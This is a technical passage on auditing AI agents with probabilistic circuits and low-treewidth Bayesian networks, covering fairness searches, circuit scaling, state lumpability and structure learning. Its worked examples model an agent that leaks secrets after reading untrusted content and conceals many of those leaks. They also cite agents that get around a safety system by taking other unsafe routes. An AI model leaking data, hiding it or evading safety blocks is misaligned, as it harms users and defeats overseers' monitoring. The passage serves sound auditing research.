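Compiling a Bayesian network means turning it into a circuit once, before any queries arrive. One way is to run variable elimination but record each operation as a node instead of carrying it out. To remove a variable X, the compiler creates a sum node for each combination of its neighbours' values. Each sum node has one input for each value of X. Each input is the product of the node for that value, the relevant table entries and any nodes left from earlier removals.

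Removing a variable therefore creates one product for each entry in the table that elimination would have filled in. By the earlier count, a network of n variables with k values each and treewidth w compiles into about n × k^(w+1) products, each with a few connections. The earlier network of 200 yes-or-no variables and treewidth 12 compiles into about 1.6 million products.

The resulting circuit automatically has the first three properties. Its products are decomposable because nodes left by separate earlier removals cover different variables. It is smooth because every input to a sum covers X and the same removed variables. It is deterministic because the inputs to a sum correspond to different values of X, so only one can be non-zero in a complete case. Vergari and colleagues therefore count models of bounded treewidth among those that compile efficiently into smooth, decomposable and deterministic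 circuits.

A small circuit need not come from a network of low treewidth. For example, a coding agent might have 30 safety rules in a fixed order, where the first rule that applies to a request determines the probability that the agent refuses it. If no rule applies, the agent uses a default probability. In a Bayesian network, refusal has 30 parents, one for each rule, so its full table needs 2^30 rows, more than a billion. Moralising links all 31 variables to one another, so the treewidth is 30.

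A decision list stores the same information in 31 numbers, one for each rule and one for the default. The circuit follows the order of the list, with a sum node for each rule that combines two cases. If the rule applies, the circuit multiplies in that rule's refusal probability, and the later rules may or may not apply. If the rule doesn't apply, the circuit moves on to the next one. When the rules apply independently, the circuit needs fewer than 300 connections. If each rule also applies to 10% of requests, rule 10 decides 0.9^9 × 0.1, or 3.9%, of them.

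This saving comes from context-specific independence, independence that holds only for some values of a variable. If rule 1 applies, whether rule 2 applies has no effect on the chance of refusal, but otherwise it can have a large effect. The graph must therefore keep the link from rule 2, and its treewidth is the same as if rule 2 always mattered. In this case an analyst could also lower the treewidth by adding helper variables that carry the decision from one rule to the next, but the circuit achieves the saving without them.

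Decision trees can be converted into circuits in the same way. Peharz describes replacing each decision with a sum node and setting its weights from the share of training examples that took each branch. Under certain conditions, the circuit makes the same predictions as the original tree. It can also handle missing inputs by summing them out, and it assigns low probability to unusual inputs, which helps detect them.

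Some wide models remain hard to query even with circuits. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that compilation can be the bottleneck, because in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the formula it comes from. Queries take time linear in the size of the circuit, but this is of little use if the circuit is too large to build.

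Van den Broeck reports a theorem suggesting that circuits, broadly defined, cover most of what any exact method for computing marginals can do. The theorem applies to any class of distributions whose marginals an algorithm can compute in polynomial time, counting each operation on real numbers as one step, even when the evidence consists of weights rather than definite values. For any such class, there are circuits of polynomial size that compute the polynomials encoding the distributions. The theorem does not establish that these circuits are decomposable or provide a way to find them.

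### Matching the query to the structure

An auditor who knows the queries in advance can choose a circuit structure that supports them. All the circuits in this table are smooth and decomposable, and the last column lists what else each query needs.

| Audit question | Query | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| How often does data leak? | Marginal | None |
| How often does it leak when there is untrusted content? | Conditional | None |
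| What is the most probable complete story of a leak? | Most probable case | Determinism |
| Which values of a few chosen variables are most probable? | MAP | Determinism after summing out the other variables |
| How severe is the harm on average? | Expected score | None for a sum of single-variable scores or decision trees; otherwise a circuit for the score with the same vtree |
| How far has a new version moved from the old one? | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Determinism in both circuits and the same vtree |
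| How often does the agent obey a written rule? | Probability of a logical constraint | A circuit for the rule with the same vtree |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as some circuits can answer a query exactly without meeting them. De Campos proved that MAP can stay hard at low treewidth, and the MAP row shows why. Compiling a low-treewidth network gives a deterministic circuit, but summing out variables can destroy the determinism. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* and *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) both derive conditions for queries that mix sums and maxima in this way.

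The divergence query compares two complete distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is the average of log(p/q) over cases drawn from p, and it is zero only when the two agree. Logarithms do not normally pass through a sum, but they do when only one term is non-zero, which is why determinism helps. Suppose an update raises the share of runs in which the agent calls the privileged tool from 22% to 30% and changes nothing else in the example circuit. The divergence from the old version to the new one is then

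0.22 × ln(0.22/0.30) + 0.78 × ln(0.78/0.70) = 0.016 nats.

Vergari and colleagues computed divergences and related quantities on circuits learned from 20 public datasets. Most calculations took less than a second. The slowest, a divergence on DNA data, took just over a minute and produced a circuit with more than three million connections. Multiplying two deterministic circuits produced a circuit only slightly bigger than the larger of the two, far below the theoretical limit.

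For a logical rule, the second circuit outputs 1 if a case obeys the rule and 0 if not. Multiplying it by the agent's circuit and summing over all variables gives the probability that the agent obeys the rule. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) describes existing compilers that turn logical formulas into such circuits, essentially by working through cases. An auditor can therefore write a rule about many variables without listing the cases that break it.

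### An exact search for discrimination

Audits of fairness have already used these methods to search a model exhaustively. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*, looked for people whose chance of a favourable decision changes sharply when they disclose a sensitive fact such as race or gender. Let d be the favourable decision, x one or more sensitive facts, and y whatever else the classifier knows about the person. The pair x, y is a discrimination pattern if

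|P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)| > δ

for a chosen threshold δ. Both probabilities are conditional queries, with every undisclosed fact summed out.

Their small example, with one sensitive attribute, two others and a threshold of 0.2, shows why partial information matters. Disclosing the sensitive attribute changes the probability by at most 0.109 if neither of the other attributes is known, and by at most 0.167 if both are. But when only the first is known, disclosing one value of the sensitive attribute changes the probability by 0.225, which is above the threshold. Checks of overall group rates and of people whose attributes are all known would both miss this pattern.

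Choi and colleagues studied naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that all the attributes are independent once the decision is known and so have treewidth 1. Even in these models, the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Their algorithm builds patterns one fact at a time and calculates an upper limit on the discrimination that adding more facts could produce. If the limit is too low, it skips every extension of that pattern. On a German credit dataset with 23 billion possible patterns, it found the most discriminatory one after examining roughly 1,700. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, it examined 0.8% of about 15,000 patterns.

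The COMPAS classifier had 2,695 patterns at a threshold of 0.1. Choi and colleagues retrained it repeatedly, each time adding a constraint against the worst remaining pattern. Three constraints removed all 2,695 patterns and only slightly worsened the fit to the data.

Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, extended the search to circuits that don't need the naive Bayes assumption. Their circuits are deterministic, have a vtree and split on the decision at the top. The two branches give the probability of any set of attributes under each decision. The attributes that most favour a decision have the highest ratio between these two probabilities, and the circuit's structural properties let us maximise this ratio exactly. The maximum gives the upper limit that the search needs, and computing it takes time at most quadratic in circuit size.

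The more general model allowed much less pruning. To find the most discriminatory pattern on COMPAS, the search examined about 37% of the possibilities and took 24 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for checking them all. On two income-prediction datasets, it examined more than three quarters of the possibilities.

Selvam and colleagues also tested circuits trained on COMPAS data that another method had altered to remove bias. The circuit trained on the most heavily altered data scored 0.022 on statistical parity, which measures the gap in favourable decisions between groups. It still had 578 patterns above a threshold of 0.05, the worst at 0.123. Long lists like this are hard to act on, so they also looked for patterns that summarise many others. In one COMPAS model with 1,164 patterns above 0.1, a single pattern and its extensions accounted for 512. That pattern concerned unmarried people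 with a low-to-medium supervision level.

Random search often found examples faster. In three seconds on COMPAS, it found 751 patterns above 0.05, while the exhaustive search, stopped after the same time, had found 347. Both methods compute each pattern's probabilities exactly, but only a completed exhaustive search can show that no pattern exists.

In these audits the circuit is the classifier, so a certificate applies directly to the classifier's decisions. The share of the population that a pattern affects is less certain because it depends on how well the model describes the population. Choi and colleagues similarly note that their guarantee of fairness between groups holds only if the naive Bayes assumption does. An auditor could run the same search on a surrogate model of an AI agent, replacing race and gender with signs of a test and the favourable decision with harm, but the certificate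 would cover only the surrogate.

### How large circuits have become

The fairness audits used datasets with 7 to 20 attributes, but circuits trained to model text and images are far larger. Their size depends mainly on the number of hidden states, which are the unrecorded alternatives that the sum nodes mix. Van den Broeck describes a 2024 text model, a hidden Markov model written as a circuit, that has 32,768 hidden states and two billion parameters.

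In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) scaled a circuit to 524,288 hidden states. In an ordinary circuit of this kind, every hidden state connects to every other, so the computation per character grows as h² for h states. The team replaced the full grid of weights with two layers of sparse connections, reducing this to about 2h^(3/2). At 262,144 states, training needed 65 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 288.

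The larger circuits fitted the data better. On a standard test of character prediction, they reached an average of 1.57 bits per character, compared with 1.69 for the best ordinary hidden Markov model (lower is better). A diffusion model, which generates text by gradually removing noise, scored 1.47 or better. The gap between the circuit and the diffusion model was much wider on a test with a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely choices the model faces at each step, was 190 for the circuit and at most 40 for the diffusion model. On images, the largest circuit, with 16,384 hidden states, also did worse than neural models.

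Adding states may not close the gap, because training leaves much of the existing capacity unused. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) trained image circuits with 16 to 2,048 hidden states and measured the mutual information between parts of the image, which is how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about another. A hidden variable with h states can carry at most log₂ h bits between two parts, so each doubling of h adds one bit of capacity. On average, the trained circuits gained only 0.23 bits per doubling. At 2,048 states they carried 3.62 of a possible 11 bits, although the mutual information in the images themselves was estimated at 8.37 bits or more.

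An auditor needs a way to detect this kind of poor fit. In *Membership Circuits*, Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues use circuits to compute exact p-values for whether a data point belongs to a given distribution. They report that their method also shows when the learned circuit fits its training data poorly.

These large circuits also support fewer queries than the small ones in the fairness audits. Their sum nodes mix hidden states that can produce the same text or image, so the circuits are not deterministic. They give exact marginal and conditional probabilities, but the table's methods for finding the most probable case and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence do not apply to them.

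## Choosing whether to model neurons, tokens or actions

Before fitting a probabilistic model of a language model, the auditor has to choose its variables. They can represent the numbers computed by neurons inside the language model, the tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes one at a time, or the actions it takes when it runs as an agent, such as reading a file or sending an email. This choice largely determines which questions the auditor can use the probabilistic model to answer, what access the auditor needs and how high the treewidth will be.

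| Level | Questions it suits | Access needed | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | How does the network respond across a whole set of inputs? | The network's weights or internal values | In the thousands or more for a large language model |
| Tokens | How likely is a certain phrase or pattern in the text? | Transcripts, and preferably token probabilities | Up to the length of the text minus one |
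| Actions | How often does the agent leak data after reading untrusted content? | Logs and a reliable way to label them | At most the number of variables minus one |

### The network's own graph

A neural network already defines a graph. Each unit applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs, so one could treat every unit as a variable and the units that feed into it as its parents.

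Suppose a unit has 4,096 inputs, as is common in language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Moralising the graph links all the inputs to one another and to the unit. These 4,097 variables must share a group, so the treewidth is at least 4,096. Even if each variable had only two values, a table over the group would have 2^4097 entries, or about 10^1233.

As with the alarm that has 60 checks, exact calculation can still be feasible at high treewidth if the tables have a simple form. Suppose every input is 0 or 1, every weight is +1 or −1, and the unit outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. A single unit is then easy to handle, because we can add the inputs one at a time and keep only the running sum, which has at most 4,097 possible values. But if 100 units share the same inputs, we have to track 100 sums at once. Even if each sum had only ten possible values, there would be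 10^100 combinations.

### Why removing connections at random doesn't help soon enough

Sparser networks might seem to solve the problem. Gao (2003), in *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, studied two-layer networks in which each of m lower variables picks d parents at random from n upper variables. He proved that, for large n, the treewidth is almost certainly negligible compared with n if m/n is below 1/(d(d − 1)). It almost certainly grows in proportion to n if m/n is above

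ln 2 / (d ln 3 − ln(1 + 2^d)).

With three parents per unit, the upper limit is 0.63. Two layers of equal size have a ratio of 1, well above that limit. Even if each unit kept only three random inputs out of 4,096, which would remove 99.9% of the connections, the treewidth would still grow in proportion to the layer's size.

The proof counts the possible ways to split the variables. If the treewidth is low, removing a few variables must split the rest into two parts with no links between them, each containing at least a third of what remains. A lower variable is compatible with such a split only if all its parents are on the same side. For three random parents, this has probability at most about (1/3)³ + (2/3)³ = 1/3, so all m lower variables are compatible with probability at most about (1/3)^m. There are about 2^n ways to divide the upper variables, so the expected number of compatible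 splits is at most about 2^n × (1/3)^m, which shrinks to zero as n grows if m exceeds 0.63n.

Gao's two limits leave a gap, and he suspected that treewidth in ordinary random graphs stops being bounded once the average number of neighbours passes one. *Rank-width of Random Graphs* (Lee, Lee and Oum, 2010) confirmed this, proving that treewidth is almost certainly at most 2 below that threshold and almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of variables above it. In Gao's model, a lower variable with two parents adds a link between them, so two equal layers give the upper variables about two neighbours each on average. That is above the threshold, so even two random inputs per unit are too many to keep treewidth bounded.

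Treewidth grows gradually just past the threshold. Do, Erde and Kang (2022) found in *A note on the width of sparse random graphs* that when the average number of neighbours is 1 + ε for a small ε, a random graph with n variables has a treewidth of the order of ε³n. At 10% above the threshold, ε³ is 0.001, so a graph with a few hundred variables may well have a low enough treewidth for exact inference, but one with millions would not.

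These theorems apply to random connections, and the connections that survive in a trained network are not random. A designer can also keep the treewidth low by choosing where to place links. Gao suggests adding variables one at a time and choosing each new variable's parents from a group of k existing variables that are all linked to one another. The treewidth then never exceeds k, however many variables the designer adds. This method only works for building a new model, so it doesn't help with a network that is already trained.

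### Small networks with exact answers

Researchers have obtained exact answers from neural networks by keeping the networks small and their values binary. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 16 × 16 black-and-white images, with 98.74% accuracy. They converted each unit into a logical circuit, joined the circuits, and compiled the result into a deterministic circuit with a vtree and 5,900 nodes. This circuit gave the exact probability that any given pixel is white, given that the network classifies the image as a one, with all 2^256 possible images treated as equally likely.

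Two networks that tell handwritten ones from twos had similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%, but differed much more in robustness. The minimum number of pixels that must be flipped to change the network's decision, averaged over all 2^256 possible images, was 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second. Accuracy was little guide to this difference. On real test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61. Nearly all possible images look like noise, so an exact average over them can be far from the average over images of handwritten digits.

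The precision of the weights also affects how hard compilation is. Compiling even a single unit is NP-hard in general, but it takes polynomial time if the weights are whole numbers of limited size. Shi and colleagues tested this on single units with 256 inputs. Units with weights rounded to two digits were still 98.6% accurate on average, but with five digits, all ten attempts at compilation ran out of memory.

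Later tools have handled somewhat larger networks. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) counts inputs exactly for binarised networks, whose weights and internal values are all +1 or −1. It handled networks with up to 200 hidden units and 784 inputs, counting within a chosen region of the input space. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) still describes methods of this general kind as limited to hundreds of neurons and a few layers. Its benchmark has 960 questions about how many small changes to an input would alter a network's output. An exact counter solved 424 of them, while the paper's new approximate counter solved 868. At the settings used, an approximate count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability.

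*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that width, rather than depth, makes Shapley values hard to compute for a binarised network. Shapley values divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs. Computing them involves averaging the output with some inputs fixed and the others summed out, for every possible choice of which to fix. This is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, but takes polynomial time at any depth if the number of units per layer is fixed. The paper's method converts the network into a tensor train, a chain of small arrays. For layers of W units with thresholds up to R, the conversion time grows as R^W because the method must track a count for every unit in a layer at once. It could be feasible for a deep network with ten units per layer, but not for one with thousands.

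Another option is to compute Shapley values on a surrogate. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) does this for models that predict a number from a standard data table. Its method takes milliseconds per prediction and runs 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at similar accuracy. The values are exact only for the surrogate.

### Circuits fitted to a language model's internal state

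An auditor who can read a language model's internal values can fit a probabilistic circuit to them without compiling the network. Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hallucination as an Anomaly* for four models with one to eight billion parameters. Their system, PCNET, takes the model's final internal state at the latest token, which may be 4,096 numbers. A small neural network compresses this to 128 numbers, and the circuit scores how typical they are of factual answers. An unusual state suggests a hallucination, a fluent but false answer.

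PCNET's score is how often it rates a hallucinated state as more suspicious than a factual one, and guessing would score 0.5. PCNET scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on two reading-comprehension datasets, but between 0.66 and 0.81 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. It was still the best of the five methods compared on TruthfulQA, but it would miss many false answers or raise many false alarms. Training also requires examples already labelled as factual or hallucinated, 500 by default.

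The circuit computes its score exactly, but the score is not the probability that an answer is false. Training pushes hallucinated states towards low scores, so the scores do not reflect how often each state occurs. PCNET also raises the density at each input node to a learned power between 0 and 1. The result generally no longer integrates to 1, so setting an input node to 1 no longer gives correct marginals. Audit questions would also be hard to phrase in terms of the 128 numbers, which have no plain meaning. PCNET is probably more useful to an auditor as a detector. A model of actions could include whether PCNET raised an alarm as a yes-or-no variable, alongside facts from the logs.

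### Tokens

A full transcript contains every token, so an auditor who models tokens has no hidden values to reconstruct. However, a language model calculates the probability of each token from all the text before it. So in a Bayesian network of a 1,000-token reply, each token would have every earlier token as a parent, and the treewidth would be 999.

Plain tables remain impractical even after most of the links are dropped, because each variable has so many possible values. With a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces, a table over two neighbouring tokens has 67 million entries and a table over three has 550 billion. A chain in which each token depends only on the previous one has treewidth 1 and is therefore feasible, but it can't represent long-range connections, such as when an agent reads a password at the start of a session and repeats it 5,000 tokens later.

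Circuits with hidden states can carry information across longer stretches of text. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) compares circuits with Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by treating both as ways to turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token. It identifies two bottlenecks: how flexibly a model can combine information from different parts of the earlier text, and how it turns its internal representation into probabilities over the vocabulary. Transformers can easily put nearly all the probability on a few tokens, but a hidden Markov model's prediction is a weighted average of fixed distributions, one for each hidden state, so it can never give a token a higher probability than the highest one among those distributions.

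Even with a perfect token model, the auditor would still have to define the event. A circuit can sum over all the texts that contain a given phrase, because the phrase is a simple pattern. But the many texts in which the agent misleads the user have no common wording, so computing the exact probability of that event would require a formal rule that picks them out. In practice, people or another AI system read the transcripts and label them, and the labels can then serve as variables.

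### Actions and labelled states

At the action level, the auditor chooses the variables and can keep their number small. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of tool actions, each preceded by a state. An auditor might record twenty yes-or-no facts about a whole run, such as whether the agent read untrusted content. Even if every fact depends on every other, the treewidth is 19 and the full table has only about a million entries. The treewidth is also at most 19 for a run of any length if the log has ten facts for each step and each fact depends only on facts from the same step or the previous one.

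This approach doesn't need access to the network, but it relies heavily on the labels. Turning plain language into formal terms is error-prone. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. An auditor who lets a language model write the definition of "data leak" should check it by hand on some of the logs.

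The choice of variables can mislead an auditor even when every label is correct. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a safety system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A model that included only the blocked actions would make the system look very effective, so the auditor also needs a variable for whether the agent completed the task safely and correctly.

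### When it is safe to merge states

The probabilities of an agent's next step depend on its whole context and its environment, such as the files it can open. If we treat all of this as one state, the agent is a Markov chain, but with far too many states to list. A state abstraction maps these detailed states to a small set of labelled ones, such as "working" or "leaking data". Monitors like ProbGuard learn a Markov chain over the labelled states, which assumes, often wrongly, that those states also form a Markov chain.

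The condition that guarantees it is called lumpability. Group the detailed states by label. For any two states s and s′ in the same group, and for every group B, we need

Σ P(s → t) = Σ P(s′ → t), summed over all states t in B.

All states that share a label must have the same probability of moving to each group. The labels then form a Markov chain, whatever state the agent starts in and however it moves within a group.

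A three-state chain is enough to show how merging can go wrong. Suppose an agent is in the state "clean" until it reads a secret, "exposed" once it has read one, and "leak" when it reveals the secret. After a leak, it starts a new task in the clean state.

| From | To clean | To exposed | To leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Leak | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the log doesn't record whether the agent has read a secret, clean and exposed both appear as "working". Lumpability fails because the probability of moving to a leak is 0 from clean and 0.2 from exposed. In the first working step after a leak, the agent is certainly clean, so the probability that it leaks next is 0. In the second, it is exposed with probability 0.1, so the probability of a leak is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. After a long stretch of work, the probability of a leak approaches 0.1. The merged process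 is not a Markov chain because this probability depends on how long the agent has been working, even though the label stays the same.

An analyst could still fit a two-state chain to a long log. For each leak, the agent spends ten steps clean and five exposed on average, so the fitted probability of a leak after a working step is 1/15. This gives the correct long-run share of steps that are leaks, 1 in 16. Questions about a single task come out wrong:

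| Leak within this many moves of starting a task | True probability | Merged chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 29.2% |
| 50 | 99.0% | 96.8% |

The merged chain overstates the risk of short tasks and understates that of long ones. Recording whether the agent has read a secret would correct this, because it restores the original three states, but a longer log would not. If clean and exposed agents both had a 5% probability of leaking at the next step, the auditor could safely merge the two states.

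Exact lumpability is rare, but approximate lumpability may be acceptable. Suppose that, for every detailed state, the probabilities of the next label are within ε of the merged chain's in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Then over n moves, the merged chain's probability for any set of label sequences is off by at most nε. With ε = 0.001, the error is at most five percentage points over 50 moves. In the example, ε is 0.133, so the bound exceeds 1 from the eighth move and is no longer informative. The bound is also of little use for rare harms. Guaranteeing an error below 1 in 100,000 over 50 moves would require ε to be below 1 in five million, and confirming that from logs would take an enormous number of runs.

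An auditor can look for signs that a state needs splitting by comparing what happens next after different histories. In the example, the agent never leaks right after its first working step, but it does so about 9% of the time after its twentieth. This is a clear sign that "working" covers at least two different situations. Splitting the state by time alone would help, but splitting it by which files the agent had read would separate the situations better. Each split leaves fewer visits for estimating each state's probabilities.

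## Learning a low-treewidth model from recorded behaviour

Once the auditor has chosen the variables, the logs can be arranged as a table with one row per run and one column per variable. Learning a model from this table means choosing a graph and then estimating its probabilities. Estimating the probabilities is mostly counting, but choosing the graph is harder because it has to fit the data and also have a treewidth low enough for exact inference. If the auditor sets a maximum treewidth in advance, queries will be tractable whichever graph is chosen.

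### The best tree

At width 1, an algorithm that Chow and Liu published in 1968 quickly finds the best possible graph:

1. For each pair of variables, compute the mutual information from the observed frequencies: I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × ln[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))].
2. Sort the pairs from the highest value to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and link each pair, unless the link would close a loop. Stop when all the variables are connected.
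4. Choose any variable as the root, point every link away from it, and estimate a table for each variable given its parent.

The first three steps produce a maximum spanning tree, the tree with the highest total mutual information. Bhattacharyya, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu*, explain why it is also the tree closest to the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For any given tree, the best tables reproduce the observed frequencies of each linked pair. The model Q then gives a run x the log probability

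ln Q(x) = Σ ln P(x_v) + Σ ln[P(x_u, x_v) / (P(x_u) × P(x_v))],

where the first sum is over variables and the second is over links. Averaged over all runs, each term in the second sum becomes a mutual information, so

D(P‖Q) = J − Σ I(X_u; X_v).

J measures the total dependence among the variables and is the same for every tree, so the best tree is the one whose links have the highest total.

Taking the strongest links first finds this tree because each link adds the same amount to the total whichever other links are chosen. If a tree omits the strongest link, adding that link closes a loop, and removing any other link in the loop leaves a tree with a total at least as high. The same reasoning applies to each later choice. For 200 variables, the algorithm scores only 19,900 pairs.

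The document-reading agent, with its untrusted content (U), privileged tool call (T), data leak (D) and concealment (H), shows what a tree can miss. In the earlier chain, the agent conceals 29.8% of leaks, whatever the content. Suppose that the true rate is 90% with untrusted content and 17% without it, which gives the same overall average. Even with unlimited logs, the pairs would score as follows:

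| Pair | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| D–H | 0.0162 |
| T–D | 0.0142 |
| U–T | 0.0092 |
| T–H | 0.0044 |
| U–H | 0.0020 |
| U–D | 0.0003 |

The first three links connect all four variables, so the algorithm returns the chain and never reaches the U–H link. The chain captures 95% of the total dependence and loses about 0.0021 nats per run. This loss is small because data leaks in just 1.2% of runs. Among runs with a leak, the loss averages 0.18 nats. A method that maximises average fit gives little weight to rare events, which are often what auditors ask about.

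### How much data a link needs

A model of width 2 could include the missing link, but the analyst would need a reason to add it. Extra links never worsen the fit to the data already collected, so most methods subtract a penalty for complexity. Scanagatta, Zaffalon and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Learning of Bounded-Treewidth Bayesian Networks from Complete and Incomplete Data Sets*, use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

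BIC = log-likelihood − (ln N / 2) × number of free parameters,

where N is the number of runs. Adding an arrow from U to H improves the log-likelihood by about 0.0021 × N. It also doubles the table for H from two rows to four, so the penalty rises by ln N. The gain exceeds the penalty only above about 4,000 runs. With fewer, BIC will on average prefer the wrong graph.

Background knowledge can lower this threshold. The agent can't conceal a leak that hasn't happened, so the analyst can fix the probability of concealment at zero in the two no-leak rows. The new arrow then adds only one free parameter, and the threshold falls to about 1,800 runs. Those runs would still contain only about four leaks with untrusted content. An auditor with a specific reason to suspect a link may do better to add the arrow by hand than to wait until there are enough runs for it to improve the score.

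Bhattacharyya and colleagues worked out how many runs Chow and Liu's algorithm needs to find a tree whose divergence from the true distribution is within ε of the best tree's. With n variables, the number grows as n/ε if the true distribution is itself a tree, and can grow as n²/ε² otherwise. For 20 variables and ε = 0.01, these expressions give 2,000 and 4 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

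The difference arises because, when the true distribution has a tree structure, errors in the estimated mutual informations of competing links tend to move together, so the ranking of the links is more reliable than the individual values. Without a true tree, the errors need not move together. Suppose three yes-or-no variables each agree with one another about three-quarters of the time. Choosing the right links may then require distinguishing an agreement rate of 75% plus ε from one of 75% minus ε, which takes about 1/ε² runs.

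*Sample-Optimal and Efficient Learning of Tree Ising models* (Daskalakis, 2020) shows that when the true model is a tree of yes-or-no variables, the algorithm can get some links wrong and still learn a distribution close to the true one in total variation distance. When the true model isn't a tree, the method in *Distribution Learning Meets Graph Structure Sampling* (2024) needs only about n/ε runs, but its guarantee is looser, allowing up to three times the best tree's divergence, plus ε.

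### Why wider graphs are harder to learn

Above width 1, links no longer contribute independently. Srebro (2013), in *Maximum Likelihood Bounded Tree-Width Markov Networks*, extended the sum over links to wider graphs. At width 2, each triangle of linked variables has its own weight, which can be negative. In the agent's model, the links U–T and T–D already explain all the dependence among those three variables. Linking U to D adds 0.0003 to the sum, so the triangle must have a weight of −0.0003 to cancel the double counting.

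The value of a link now depends on which others are present, so adding the strongest links first can lead to a poor graph. This dependence is a bigger obstacle than the number of candidates, since the greedy method finds the best of the 20^18 possible trees on 20 variables almost at once.

Srebro proved that finding the best network is NP-hard even at width 2 with yes-or-no variables. Korhonen and Parviainen (2013), in *Exact Learning of Bounded Tree-width Bayesian Networks*, give a short proof for Bayesian networks at any fixed width w of 2 or more. They start from the NP-hard problem of keeping as many of a graph's links as possible without exceeding width w. They create one variable for each node and one for each link. A link's variable scores one point if its parents are the two nodes that the link joins, and every other choice of parents scores zero. A network of width w can then score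 m points exactly when m links can be kept, so a fast learning algorithm would also solve the original problem quickly.

Approximation guarantees are weak. Srebro describes a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves at least 1/(8^k × k! × (k + 1)!) of the best possible improvement over a model with no links, where k is the maximum width. At width 2, that is 1/768.

Restricting the graph to a polytree doesn't remove the difficulty either. Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2026) note in *Exact and Approximate Algorithms for Polytree Learning* that finding the best polytree is NP-hard even with at most two parents per variable. However, they prove a better guarantee for a simple greedy method. If each variable has at most k parents, the method gets within a factor of k + 1 of the best score, with scores measured relative to a graph with no links.

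### Methods that work in practice

For a small model, the auditor can still find the best network. Korhonen and Parviainen's algorithm takes roughly 3^n × n^w steps, and 3^n is 14 million for 15 variables but about 10^19 for 40. Berg, Järvisalo and Malone (2014), in *Learning Optimal Bounded Treewidth Bayesian Networks via Maximum Satisfiability*, expressed the task as weighted logical conditions and used a general-purpose solver to maximise the total weight of the conditions satisfied. Their experiments went up to 30 variables. That may be enough for an auditor who has labelled twenty facts about each run, but not for one who records ten facts at each of fifty steps.

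Larger models need heuristics. Scanagatta, Corani and colleagues (2016) introduced one called k-greedy in *Learning Treewidth-Bounded Bayesian Networks with Thousands of Variables*. It puts the variables in a random order and finds the best network for the first k + 1. It then adds the others one at a time, using a construction Gao suggested for keeping treewidth at or below k, and gives each variable the best-scoring parents the construction allows. It repeats this with new orders until time runs out, then returns the best-scoring network.

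Scanagatta and colleagues compared k-greedy at width 4 with a solver that had no limit on width. These are some of the BIC scores, where closer to zero is better:

| Dataset | Variables | No width limit | k-greedy, width 4 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15 | −200,142 | −200,431 | 0.1% |
| Mushroom | 22 | −53,104 | −57,021 | 7.4% |
| Community | 100 | −77,555 | −82,633 | 6.5% |
| Hill | 100 | −1,277 | −1,284 | 0.5% |

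The number of variables is a poor predictor of how much the treewidth limit lowers the BIC score. The two datasets with 100 variables have very different shortfalls, and the mushroom data, with only 22 variables, have the largest. A BIC difference above 10 conventionally counts as very strong evidence, so a shortfall of thousands means that the low-treewidth model is missing real structure. Some of the shortfall comes from the search rather than the limit, since a slower version of the algorithm reached −55,785 on the mushroom data at the same treewidth.

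In all 42 experiments on datasets with 400 to 10,000 variables, k-greedy beat the only other width-limited method that could handle them. The 2018 paper improved on k-greedy with k-MAX, which more carefully chooses the order in which variables are added to the network. At each step, k-MAX favours the variable whose best available parents come closest to the best it could have, so it postpones variables whose good parents aren't yet in the network. At each of the three widths tested, k-MAX found a much better network than k-greedy in at least 67 of 74 experiments.

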